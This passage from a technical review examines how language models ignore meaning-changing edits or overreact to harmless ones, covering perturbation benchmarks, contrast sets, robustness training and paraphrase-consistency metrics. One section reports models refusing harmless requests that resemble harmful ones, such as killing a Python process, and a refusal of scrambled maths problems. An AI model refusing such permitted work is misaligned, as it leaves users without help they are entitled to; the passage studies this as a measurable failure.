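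Models have since solved nearly all of the unedited problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists scores on that set of 96.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96.0% for GPT-5 as of January 2026. Hao and colleagues showed with their kernel variants that altered problems remained harder for 2025 models.

Difficulty matters less in school arithmetic. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested about 100 edited versions of GSM8K problems for each of 13 kinds of edit and counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Negation, which often changes the correct answer, had by far the largest effect, altering the outcome in 7% of cases for GPT-5 and 15% for GPT-4o. Spelling mistakes altered it in 1% of cases for each. Larger models coped better with spelling mistakes but not much better with negation. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama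 3.1, the figure fell from 10% to 2% for spelling and from 22% to 18% for negation. Otmakhova and colleagues say that the models failed to account for the changed premise. However, the score doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the old ones, and it includes some negations that leave the answer the same, such as "not unafraid" for "afraid".

### Familiar puzzles made easy

If an edit makes a problem easier and a model still gets it wrong, difficulty is not a good explanation for the error. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles, most of them trivial. In a variant of Fibonacci's puzzle about multiplying rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence. Another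 variant included a statement that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typo.

Models usually did worse on the puzzles when they reasoned at length than when they answered more directly. Qwen3-32B solved 68% of them without extended reasoning and 37% with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 73% without it and 53% with it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38%, compared with 30% for the ordinary model that Jang and colleagues paired it with.

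The reasoning models had mostly read the altered condition correctly. Jang and colleagues used a language model to check the first 15 paragraphs of each solution for signs that the solver had understood the condition, and Qwen3-32B passed 96% of the time on the puzzles. It then dropped the altered condition later in its reasoning. When the researchers stopped its reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the unaltered problems fell from 73% to 29%. Adding a note, such as one saying that the problem contained no typos, raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%.

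These models treated the edit as a slip by the writer, which is often helpful, as when someone reads "delvier" as "deliver". It is less reasonable for "permanently infertile", because the words are correctly spelled and the sentence makes sense. Still, a person who knew the original puzzle might suspect a trick or a mistake. Some of the altered puzzles also allowed several plausible answers, so Jang and colleagues had to add instructions, such as asking for the simplest valid solution. The 80 puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so a model that fails on one idea can lose many points.

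Newer experiments found the same behaviour in probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version with altered rules in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended switching. The paper also disguised classic paradoxes by changing the story but keeping the probabilities. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% on average, so the models also tended to miss a familiar solution when the story was new.

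### Refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but some harmless requests differ from dangerous ones by only a word or two. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program. If "Python process" were replaced with a word for a person, a model should refuse. A model that refuses both requests has kept its answer after an edit that changed the correct response.

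Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure this. It contains 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of the harmless prompts, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to over-reliance on particular words. The harmful prompts detect models that answer everything, which is the more dangerous form of excess invariance.

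A wrongful refusal can be excess invariance or oversensitivity, depending on which request it is compared with. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a person or how to "kill" a Python process, but explains how to "stop" the process. Compared with the request about a person, the refusal to explain how to "kill" the process is excess invariance, because the meaning changed but the answer did not. Compared with the "stop" request, the same refusal is oversensitivity, because the answer changed although the meaning did not. In both cases the model gives too much weight to the word "kill", and either kind of test can reveal this mistake.

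Refusals of this sort still occur. One example may be Claude Opus 4.6 refusing scrambled mathematics problems in tests by Golikov and colleagues. If so, the resemblance was in the text's format rather than in any one word, so a list of alarming words would not have caught it.

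## Does curing one failure worsen the other?

To make a model less oversensitive, developers often train it on edited copies of its examples, each with the original answer attached. The model learns to keep its answer over a set of nearby texts. If some of those texts have a different correct answer, the same training teaches excess invariance. The argument runs as follows:

1. Robustness training makes a model's answer constant over a region around each training example.
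2. Researchers define the region with a stand-in for meaning, such as the number of changed characters or the similarity of two embeddings.
3. The stand-in is imperfect, so the region contains some label-changing edits.
4. The trained model therefore keeps its answer after those edits, which is excess invariance.

Suppose a model f gives the same answer for every text in a region S, and S contains two texts a and b that the oracle O labels differently, so O(a) ≠ O(b). Since f(a) = f(b), f must be wrong about at least one of them. If f is right about the original text, its errors fall on the edits that change the label.

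The earlier question was whether the Supplier is obliged to deliver within 30 days. A model that ignores every edit of up to two characters will still answer correctly when "deliver" is misspelled as "delvier", but it will also answer yes when "30" becomes "300". Ignoring the change from "shall" to "must" requires a limit of five characters, which would also ignore the change from "shall" to "may". A limit of zero avoids these mistakes but gives no protection against typos.

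The proof doesn't show that training makes a model worse, because an ordinary model might already answer yes to "300". It also assumes a perfectly constant answer, while most training only pushes a model toward one. Only experiments can show how much excess invariance the training adds.

### Digits that changed under a certified classifier

The argument comes from research on images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label are closer to x than any input with a different label. Character counts are not aligned on the contract sentence, because "must" keeps the meaning of "shall" but is further from it than "may", which changes the meaning.

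A better measure is hard to find, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance, one could store a single example of each label and always label new inputs correctly by choosing the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance that is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others. Gardner and colleagues faced much the same problem when they considered automating label-changing edits.

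Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which classifiers had become strongly robust. Their program took an image of one digit, searched rotated, shifted and resized images of other digits for a close match, and changed the first image to look more like it. In one version, no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's 100 images and 88% of the handmade ones.

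One of the tested classifiers had a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that its output stays the same under a stated set of edits. For 87% of the standard test images, the proof guaranteed the right digit after any change within the 0.4 limit. On the program's images, this classifier gave the original digit 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that never changed its answer would get about the same scores. The proof was correct, but it covered images that people no longer read as the same digit.

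The two-line proof does not compare classifiers, but Tramèr and colleagues did. On the images that people had relabelled under the 0.4 limit, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new labels 51% of the time. Five robust classifiers, some designed to withstand other kinds of change, agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Among the classifiers that the team trained themselves, those that tolerated larger changes agreed with people less.

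The harm also extended to larger changes than the benefit did. A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2 had almost no protection against changes of 0.3, where an attack reduced its accuracy to 6%. Yet it did worse than an ordinary classifier on label-changing edits of that size. So training may produce excess invariance outside the region it covers, even when that region is too small to contain any label-changing edits.

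### Why test accuracy can hide the problem

A classifier can ignore changes that matter and still do well on a test. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which the true label z is +1 or −1. The oracle assigns the label from the sign of one feature, x₁ = z/2. Another feature, x₂, is also +1 or −1, but outside the dataset it matches z only slightly more than half the time.

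Datasets tend to leave out unusual cases, and in the cleaned-up dataset x₂ matches z with probability at least 1 − α/2, where α is small. A classifier that uses only x₂ is then almost always right. Its predictions still match the dataset's labels if an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.99, because this can't take x₂ from 1 to below 0. But moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label, so the attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input, even though it looks accurate and robust on the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ *overly robust*. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

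A set of contracts could have the same flaw. If every delivery clause in it used "shall", a model trained on it could learn that delivery clauses create duties and ignore the verb. It would do well on similar clauses, and typos in "shall" would not affect it, but it would still classify a clause as creating a duty after "shall" was changed to "may".

Varying the irrelevant features during training should discourage such shortcuts. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, their robust classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained to tolerate large changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no image method had yet reduced excess invariance without losing robustness to harmless changes.

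### Synonyms and opposites

Chen and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on text with BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019, mainly using MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of robustness training. SAFER randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training and keeps the original labels, while A2T adds examples generated by attacking the model.

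They then attacked each model by replacing words with synonyms, to make it change its answer, or with opposites, to find a replacement that left its answer unchanged. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack | Opposite-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
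| BERT | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |

SAFER greatly reduced oversensitivity but raised excess invariance by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Accuracy fell by 0.2 and 1.6 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the damage. On the Quora question pairs, the success rate of the opposite-word attack also rose by about 5 points after SAFER training, and accuracy did not fall. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects on both tasks.

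Still, the opposite-word attack succeeded more than half the time on MNLI before any robustness training, so SAFER worsened an existing weakness but did not cause most of it.

The results for A2T are less discouraging. On MNLI, it reduced the success rate of synonym attacks by 11 to 15 points and changed the rate for attacks using opposites by only about 1 point. For BERT on the Quora pairs, it reduced the rate from 21% to 15% for synonyms and from 45% to 36% for opposites. A2T protected less against synonym attacks than SAFER did, so the trade-off may appear only when training strongly pushes a model to keep its answer the same. The trade-off also depends on the kind of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of swapping in opposites, SAFER's trade-off appeared on the Quora pairs but not clearly on MNLI.

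The reason SAFER had this effect is uncertain. Its near-synonyms came from word embeddings, which often place opposites close together because words like "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar sentences. Some of the training swaps may therefore have reversed the meaning while keeping the old label, as the argument predicts. Alternatively, the model may have learned from genuine synonyms that changing a single word rarely matters, and applied this to opposites too. Better synonym lists would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

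### Where the argument can fail

The two-line proof applies only to regions where the correct answer varies. If the oracle defines the region so that every text in it has the same correct answer, a constant model that is right about the original is right about all of them, and the two goals don't logically conflict. Finding every such text is as hard as the task itself, but training can use a subset. For example, consistently renaming the variables in a mathematics problem is always safe, and people can check a list of paraphrases. The remaining risk is that the model also keeps its answer constant for edits outside the list, as the digit classifiers did.

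Edits that preserve a text's label are also less common than researchers tend to assume. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a small check in which people labelled financial sentences that two attacks had rewritten. All the rewrites should have kept their original labels, but only 59% did for one attack and 50% for the other. Paraphrases from a model not built to fool the classifier always kept theirs. This makes sense because an attack searches for edits that flip a classifier's answer, and some of those edits also change the correct label. Training on such texts with their old labels would teach a model to ignore changes in meaning.

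Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues assumed that swapping a word for its opposite changes the label, although they conceded that it sometimes doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues instead had people label their altered images. The assumption could exaggerate the trade-off, because when a swap leaves the label unchanged, a more stable model will correctly keep its answer more often, and each of these correct answers counts as a successful attack. The attacker also needs only one such swap per sentence pair. The results on the Quora pairs are harder to explain this way, because putting an opposite into one of two duplicate questions usually makes them different questions.

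### Tests on larger models

BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a recent large language model. That would require training the same model with and without robustness training, then testing both versions on edits that change the meaning and edits that don't. Ismailov and Asanova tested much newer models on both kinds of edit but didn't train any. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still says that robust models generally capture fewer fine distinctions, based on earlier theory and experiments.

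Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained newer models, four versions of Llama and Qwen with up to 8 billion parameters. Training on several wordings of each instruction generally helped, but the gap between the best and worst wording remained as high as 40% to 57% of performance. They scored the models only on equivalent wordings, so the study can't show whether excess invariance rose. Testing for this would have been useful because one of the methods they compared, CoIN, is meant to separate prompts that look alike but differ in meaning.

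The closest test on a larger model used a simulated robot. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that chooses a robot's movements from a camera image and an instruction. It completed 85.6% of tasks when instructions matched the training wording exactly, but only 47.6% when they were reworded. After further training on 210 phrasings, each paired with the right movements, it completed 83.6% of tasks with reworded instructions. A control model given the same amount of extra training on the original wordings completed only 50.8%.

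Li and colleagues checked whether the model had stopped using its instructions by giving it the instruction for a different task in the same scene and counting how often it completed the original task anyway. It did so 2.4% of the time before the training on paraphrases and 2.8% afterwards. The edits were fairly small, since the tasks differed only in the phrase identifying which bowl to pick up. In a second set of tasks, where only the instruction identified the goal, the drop in performance from rewording shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0, and the model never completed the original task under a wrong instruction.

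This is good evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, but the model had only ten tasks to tell apart in each set. The check also doesn't show that the model carried out the new instruction, because a robot that did nothing useful would get the same score.

A language model had approved all of the experiment's paraphrases, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 used for evaluation changed the task. Even so, the training did not produce a model that ignored its instructions. One likely reason is that the training data included other tasks with similar instructions but different correct movements, so ignoring the instruction would have led to errors.

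Training that rewards only consistency has no such safeguard. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, to give the same answer to paraphrased yes-or-no questions about X-rays. The model ended up answering "Yes" to every question, which is consistent but useless. Adding a penalty for wrong answers prevented this collapse. The share of questions whose answer changed under paraphrase fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be chance. As the BERT results show, though, steady accuracy doesn't rule out a smaller rise in excess invariance.

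### Whether networks lean towards one failure

If a network could detect an edit only by reacting to it, teaching it to ignore harmless edits might leave it unable to detect important ones. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, studied how detecting an edit relates to reacting to it. They gave texts random labels, applied an edit such as a typo to some of the texts with one label, and trained a model to predict the labels. Since only the edit carried information about the labels, the model's success showed how easily it learned to detect the edit. Separately, they trained models on the real labels and measured how much the same edit reduced accuracy.

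Across four models and eight kinds of edit, the edits that a model detected most easily were generally the ones that hurt its performance most. The correlation between ease of detection and robustness was −0.64 on film reviews, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on Quora questions. Part of this may reflect how drastic the edits were. Writing "qui3t" for "quiet" throughout a text is easy to detect and also destroys familiar words. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

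They also found that adding edited examples to the training data helped most with the edits that models detected most easily. Models can therefore learn to ignore an edit they can detect. But all eight edits were meant to preserve the label, so the study doesn't show whether the added training made models less responsive to edits that do change it.

Theoretical evidence also points to a bias in the other direction. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. They define the sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at an input as the number of symbols that would each change the output if flipped. The function's average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of length n. This average is 1 for a function that returns the first bit of a string and about √n for one that checks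 whether most bits are 1. For parity, which checks whether the number of 1s is even, it is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer can compute a function like parity on long inputs only if its weights are almost exactly right. Let L be the average squared change in its output when the weights move a tiny distance in a random direction. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, as inputs get longer,

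L ≥ (average sensitivity / n) − a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider.

The fraction is 1 for parity, so even a minute change to the weights ruins the answers on long enough inputs. For the first-bit function it is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the theorem does not imply this fragility. Transformers average information across many tokens, which dilutes the effect of each one. Layer normalisation, a later rescaling step, can magnify a tiny difference, but a small error in the weights disrupts the magnification.

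Training seldom finds such isolated settings. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions, and had them label the rest. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive to input changes than the true ones, and the gap was larger when there was less training data. With too few examples, these networks tended to keep the same label after changes that should have altered it, which resembles excess invariance.

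This doesn't explain why a model would miss "may" in a contract, because the answer there depends on a few words, and transformers learn functions of a few symbols well. A closer match in language would be a long chain of nested negations, each of which reverses the meaning. Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty, because each running total depends only on the previous total and the next symbol. With such steps, Hahn and Rofin found no comparable fragility on inputs of around 300 symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication and finding a median as other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

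The theorem applies to encoders such as BERT, which process a whole text at once. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it holds for the left-to-right networks behind most chatbots. They caution that it has no direct implications for real-world data, where a bias toward low sensitivity may help or hurt depending on the task.

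## Paired tests that score both properties

To show whether training has fixed one failure by worsening the other, a test must include both edits that change the meaning and edits that don't, and it must give a useless program a low score.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets because ordinary test sets have gaps that a model can exploit. In DROP, a set of questions about numbers and events in a passage, 2 is the most common answer to questions beginning "How many". The training and test questions come from the same writers, so a model that has learned their habits does well on both.

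Their remedy is to take a test item x, called the pivot, and have an expert edit it slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. Let d be a distance between texts and ε a small limit. The *local decision boundary* around x consists of all nearby texts with their correct answers:

{(x′, O(x′)) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample from this collection. A model passes the set if f(x′) = O(x′) for every member, including the pivot. *Contrast consistency* is the share of sets that the model passes. In practice nobody computes d, because the experts decide what counts as a small edit.

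The set below comes from MATRES, a collection of news sentences in which the task is to say which of two events happened first.

| Version | Which happened first? |
|---|---|
| "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." | The selection |
| "Once Colonel Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression." | The selection |
| "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked as a NASA astronaut." | The progression |

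Moving the clause preserves the label, but replacing "once" with "before" changes it. A program that always answers "the selection" gets two of the three right, as does a program that assumes events happen in the order the sentence mentions them. Both have 67% accuracy on this set but fail it, because passing requires all three answers to be correct.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took an expert one to three minutes. When they tested models that were at or near the best of the time, scores fell by 5 to 26 points on all ten datasets. The table shows five of the datasets. The DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are accuracies.

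| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Numbers and events in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | What does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

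On four datasets, the researchers answered items that their colleagues had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and the models' scores fell further on all four, so added difficulty alone does not explain the models' drop.

The last row of the table is a clear case of excess invariance. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Each set has one original and one edited sentence, each with two plausible attachments, so random guessing would pass 25% of the sets. The parser passed 17.3%. Its scores imply that it got exactly one of the two sentences right in 76% of the sets (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3), which generally means that it chose the same attachment both times.

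Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one. Experts label only a few of the texts near each pivot, so a model that passes may still make mistakes on the others.

### Two rates and their average

Contrast consistency is a single number, so it doesn't show in which direction a model errs. Two separate rates do:

invariance rate = (label-preserving pairs with f(x′) = f(x)) / (all label-preserving pairs)

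change alignment = (label-changing pairs with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / (all label-changing pairs)

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines both rates this way for a suite of criminal cases. The invented counts below show how four programs would do on 100 pairs of each kind.

| Program | Invariance rate | Change alignment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
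| Always changes its answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Sluggish model | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Jumpy model | 55% | 95% | 75% |

The average hides which kind of error a model makes. A lawyer checking a revised contract would do better with the jumpy model, which misses 5 changes in meaning, than with the sluggish one, which misses 45, yet both have the same average. Pooling all the pairs is even worse if one kind is more common. With 900 label-preserving pairs and 100 label-changing ones, the program that never changes its answer would score 90%.

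Change alignment also counts any change, right or wrong. A stricter score requires the correct answer before and after the edit:

correct updates = (label-changing pairs with f(x) = O(x) and f(x′) = O(x′)) / (all label-changing pairs)

If the jumpy model gets both answers right in only 60 of the 95 pairs where it changed its answer, requiring both to be correct lowers its score from 95% to 60%. The invariance rate has a similar flaw, because it counts a repeated wrong answer as a success. Adding the same requirement there amounts to computing contrast consistency separately for each kind of edit.

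Large benchmark suites have tested harmless edits more widely than label-changing ones. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested harmless edits on a wide range of tasks, but label-changing edits only on BoolQ and IMDb, where contrast sets already existed. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite for checking models against the EU's AI Act, uses the same two sources. Its BoolQ prompt shows the model the original question with its correct answer, followed by an edited question whose answer is always the opposite. A program that reversed whatever answer it saw would score 100% without reading the passage. Mixing in edits that keep the answer would lower its score.

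Some models return a score instead of an answer, so the two rates need adapting. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that rate how well a caption fits an image. It measures how far the rating moves when the caption is only reworded, and how often the rating falls when an edit makes the caption false, which would happen half the time by chance.

### Errors that multiply across paraphrases

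Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, whatever their wording, and makes its mistakes at random. The chance that it answers all six versions of a question correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A test that requires a correct answer to every version would make this model look erratic, although it just has an ordinary error rate.

Gu and Chen (2026) used such a test in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 logic questions, each with four rewrites that keep or reverse the answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them, compared with 96.9% for the reasoning model o4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini did worst on the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". It got both that version and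 the original right 72.4% of the time. The figure was 84.6% for double negation, 94.6% for a single negation and 98.7% for the passive voice. Multiplying the four figures gives 57%, close to the observed 60.3%. The low total therefore comes from large losses on the contrapositive and double negation, combined with smaller losses on the other two rewrites.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from this multiplication. They gave nine models 50 theorems, with about six paraphrases per theorem, and asked whether each statement was true. The table shows the most and least consistent models and one from the middle. Its last column is accuracy raised to the sixth power.

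| Model | Accuracy | All versions right | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 40% |

A 10-point gap in accuracy became a 32-point gap in consistency, but multiplication alone would have produced a gap of about 40 points. Thomas and Thomas confirmed this estimate by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among the items 10,000 times, which gave an expected gap of 40.3 points. The models were on average about 9 points more consistent than the shuffled answers because their mistakes tended to fall on the same theorems.

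Their corrected measure, the *conditional inconsistency rate*, takes the theorems that a model gets right in their original form and gives the share for which at least one paraphrase leads to a wrong answer. On the 43 theorems that every model got right, the rate was 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% (18 theorems) for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each item, Haiku still got at least one paraphrase reliably wrong for 35.4% of the theorems it got right in their original form, so most of its changed answers were not random variation. The models in the middle were too close together to rank.

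This correction makes the comparison fairer, since all the models start from theorems they know, but the chance of at least one failure still rises with the number of paraphrases. A model that failed each paraphrase independently 9% of the time would fail at least one of six in 43% of cases. A user who asks a question once has only the 9% chance of a failure, so the share of individual paraphrases that flip an answer is a more useful figure, and it can be compared between tests with different numbers of paraphrases.

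Another problem is that all 50 theorems are true, so a program that always answered "true" would have a perfect conditional inconsistency rate of zero. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false version of each theorem by making one small edit, such as dropping a condition or shifting a boundary by one, and proved each one false with a counterexample. On the mixed set, with true and false statements counted equally, the always-true program scores 50%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% and Haiku 89.3%. Sonnet rejected 86% of the false theorems in every wording but accepted only 74% of the true ones in every wording. For Haiku, the figures were 82% and 50%. Rewording led the models to reject a true theorem more often than to accept a false one.

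### How much the wording alone matters

An edit that changes the meaning also changes the words, and rewording alone can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. They swapped the gender in one version and paraphrased one sentence, leaving gender alone, in another. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

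The smaller model still made errors, since it should not have changed its answers after either edit. The comparison shows that it is oversensitive to edits in general and gives little reason to think it is especially sensitive to gender.

The paraphrase has to be about as large as the edit. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model write, for each edited text x′, a paraphrase x″ of the original that changed nearly the same share of tokens. They then calculated

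Δ = D(x, x′) − D(x, x″)

for each case and tested whether the average was above zero. D measures how far the model's answer moved. It can be a simple count of flips, but a flip count misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence registers it. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities for each possible answer k before and after the edit, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

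D = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

This is 0 when the probabilities don't change and 1 when P and Q have no possible answer in common.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient cases with three yes-or-no questions about each. Its creators had reported in 2025 that gender and writing style affected language models' treatment advice. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add expressions of uncertainty, or add colorful language such as exclamations and "really". Combining the four edits and three questions with five measures of change and two Llama models made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colorful language on the 8-billion-parameter model.

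With 100 cases, the tests could easily miss a small effect. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. The method can still detect a large effect. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt would not have been an adequate baseline. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had more effect than repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not clearly larger than a paraphrase's.

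One gender effect stood out from the effect of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 38%. The model was usually far more certain than that, so the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Counting only changed answers might therefore have made the model look unbiased. In DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people such as whether to approve a loan, none of the 14 demographic comparisons on Llama models showed an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing, although some of the raw effects were twice as large.

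Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare every edit with a paraphrase of matching size, to measure probabilities rather than count flipped answers, to use regression when they expect an effect in a particular direction, and to test whether the difference could be due to chance. Probabilities are hard to measure for long written answers and for commercial models that don't reveal them.

Their comparison also works for edits that should change the answer, where it links the two rates. Suppose a model changes its answer after 60 of 100 label-changing edits, and after 40 of 100 paraphrases of the same size. Only about 20 of the 60 changes can be credited to the meaning:

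change alignment − (1 − invariance rate) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

The program that never changes its answer scores 0 on this measure, and so does the one that always does.

### What a joint test needs

The relative size of the two kinds of edit affects the scores. If the label-changing edits are larger, a model that changes its answer more often when more text is altered will do well on both rates without understanding the text. If the label-preserving edits are whole-sentence paraphrases and the label-changing edits swap a single word, a model that understands the text may look worse than it is.

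An oracle also has to check the edits, including those that seem harmless. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for Thomas and Thomas, and 7 of the 15 they audited in one category were wrong, mostly because a theorem that holds in one direction had become an "if and only if". A simple automatic check caught all seven by flagging any paraphrase that at least six of the nine models rejected after accepting the original. With a similar threshold, it found 4 bad paraphrases in 129 groups from MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four models. The check treats agreement among models as evidence that the label is wrong, so it will flag a sound item if most models share a weakness. A person still has to review the items it flags.

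Manual review can also leave doubts about the correct answers. Gu and Chen reviewed all their questions by hand, but GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". They counted all 119 answers as errors and attributed them to excessive caution. If the questions infer "some" from "all", the answer was defensible, because in modern logic "all unicorns are white" is true when there are no unicorns, while "some unicorns are white" is false. Less careful checking is common. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to write 3,000 edited items, and people reviewed a tenth of them.

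Test designers should not choose edits by checking which ones make a single model fail. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* searched for small edits to MMLU questions that changed one model's answers but not other models' answers. The targeted model's accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points, while models not used in the search lost at most 10. A test built from such edits would rank the targeted model last regardless of its general ability.

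Finally, the test edits must not appear in the training data. Gardner and colleagues published no matching training sets because a model could learn new shortcuts from the editors' habits. But the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets have been public since 2020, so recent models may have been trained on them. A model trained on both kinds of edit should also be tested on changes that its training data left out. If that data reversed meanings only by swapping words such as "max" and "min", the test should also include other changes, such as altered numbers or a deleted exception.

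## Code: edits judged by running the program

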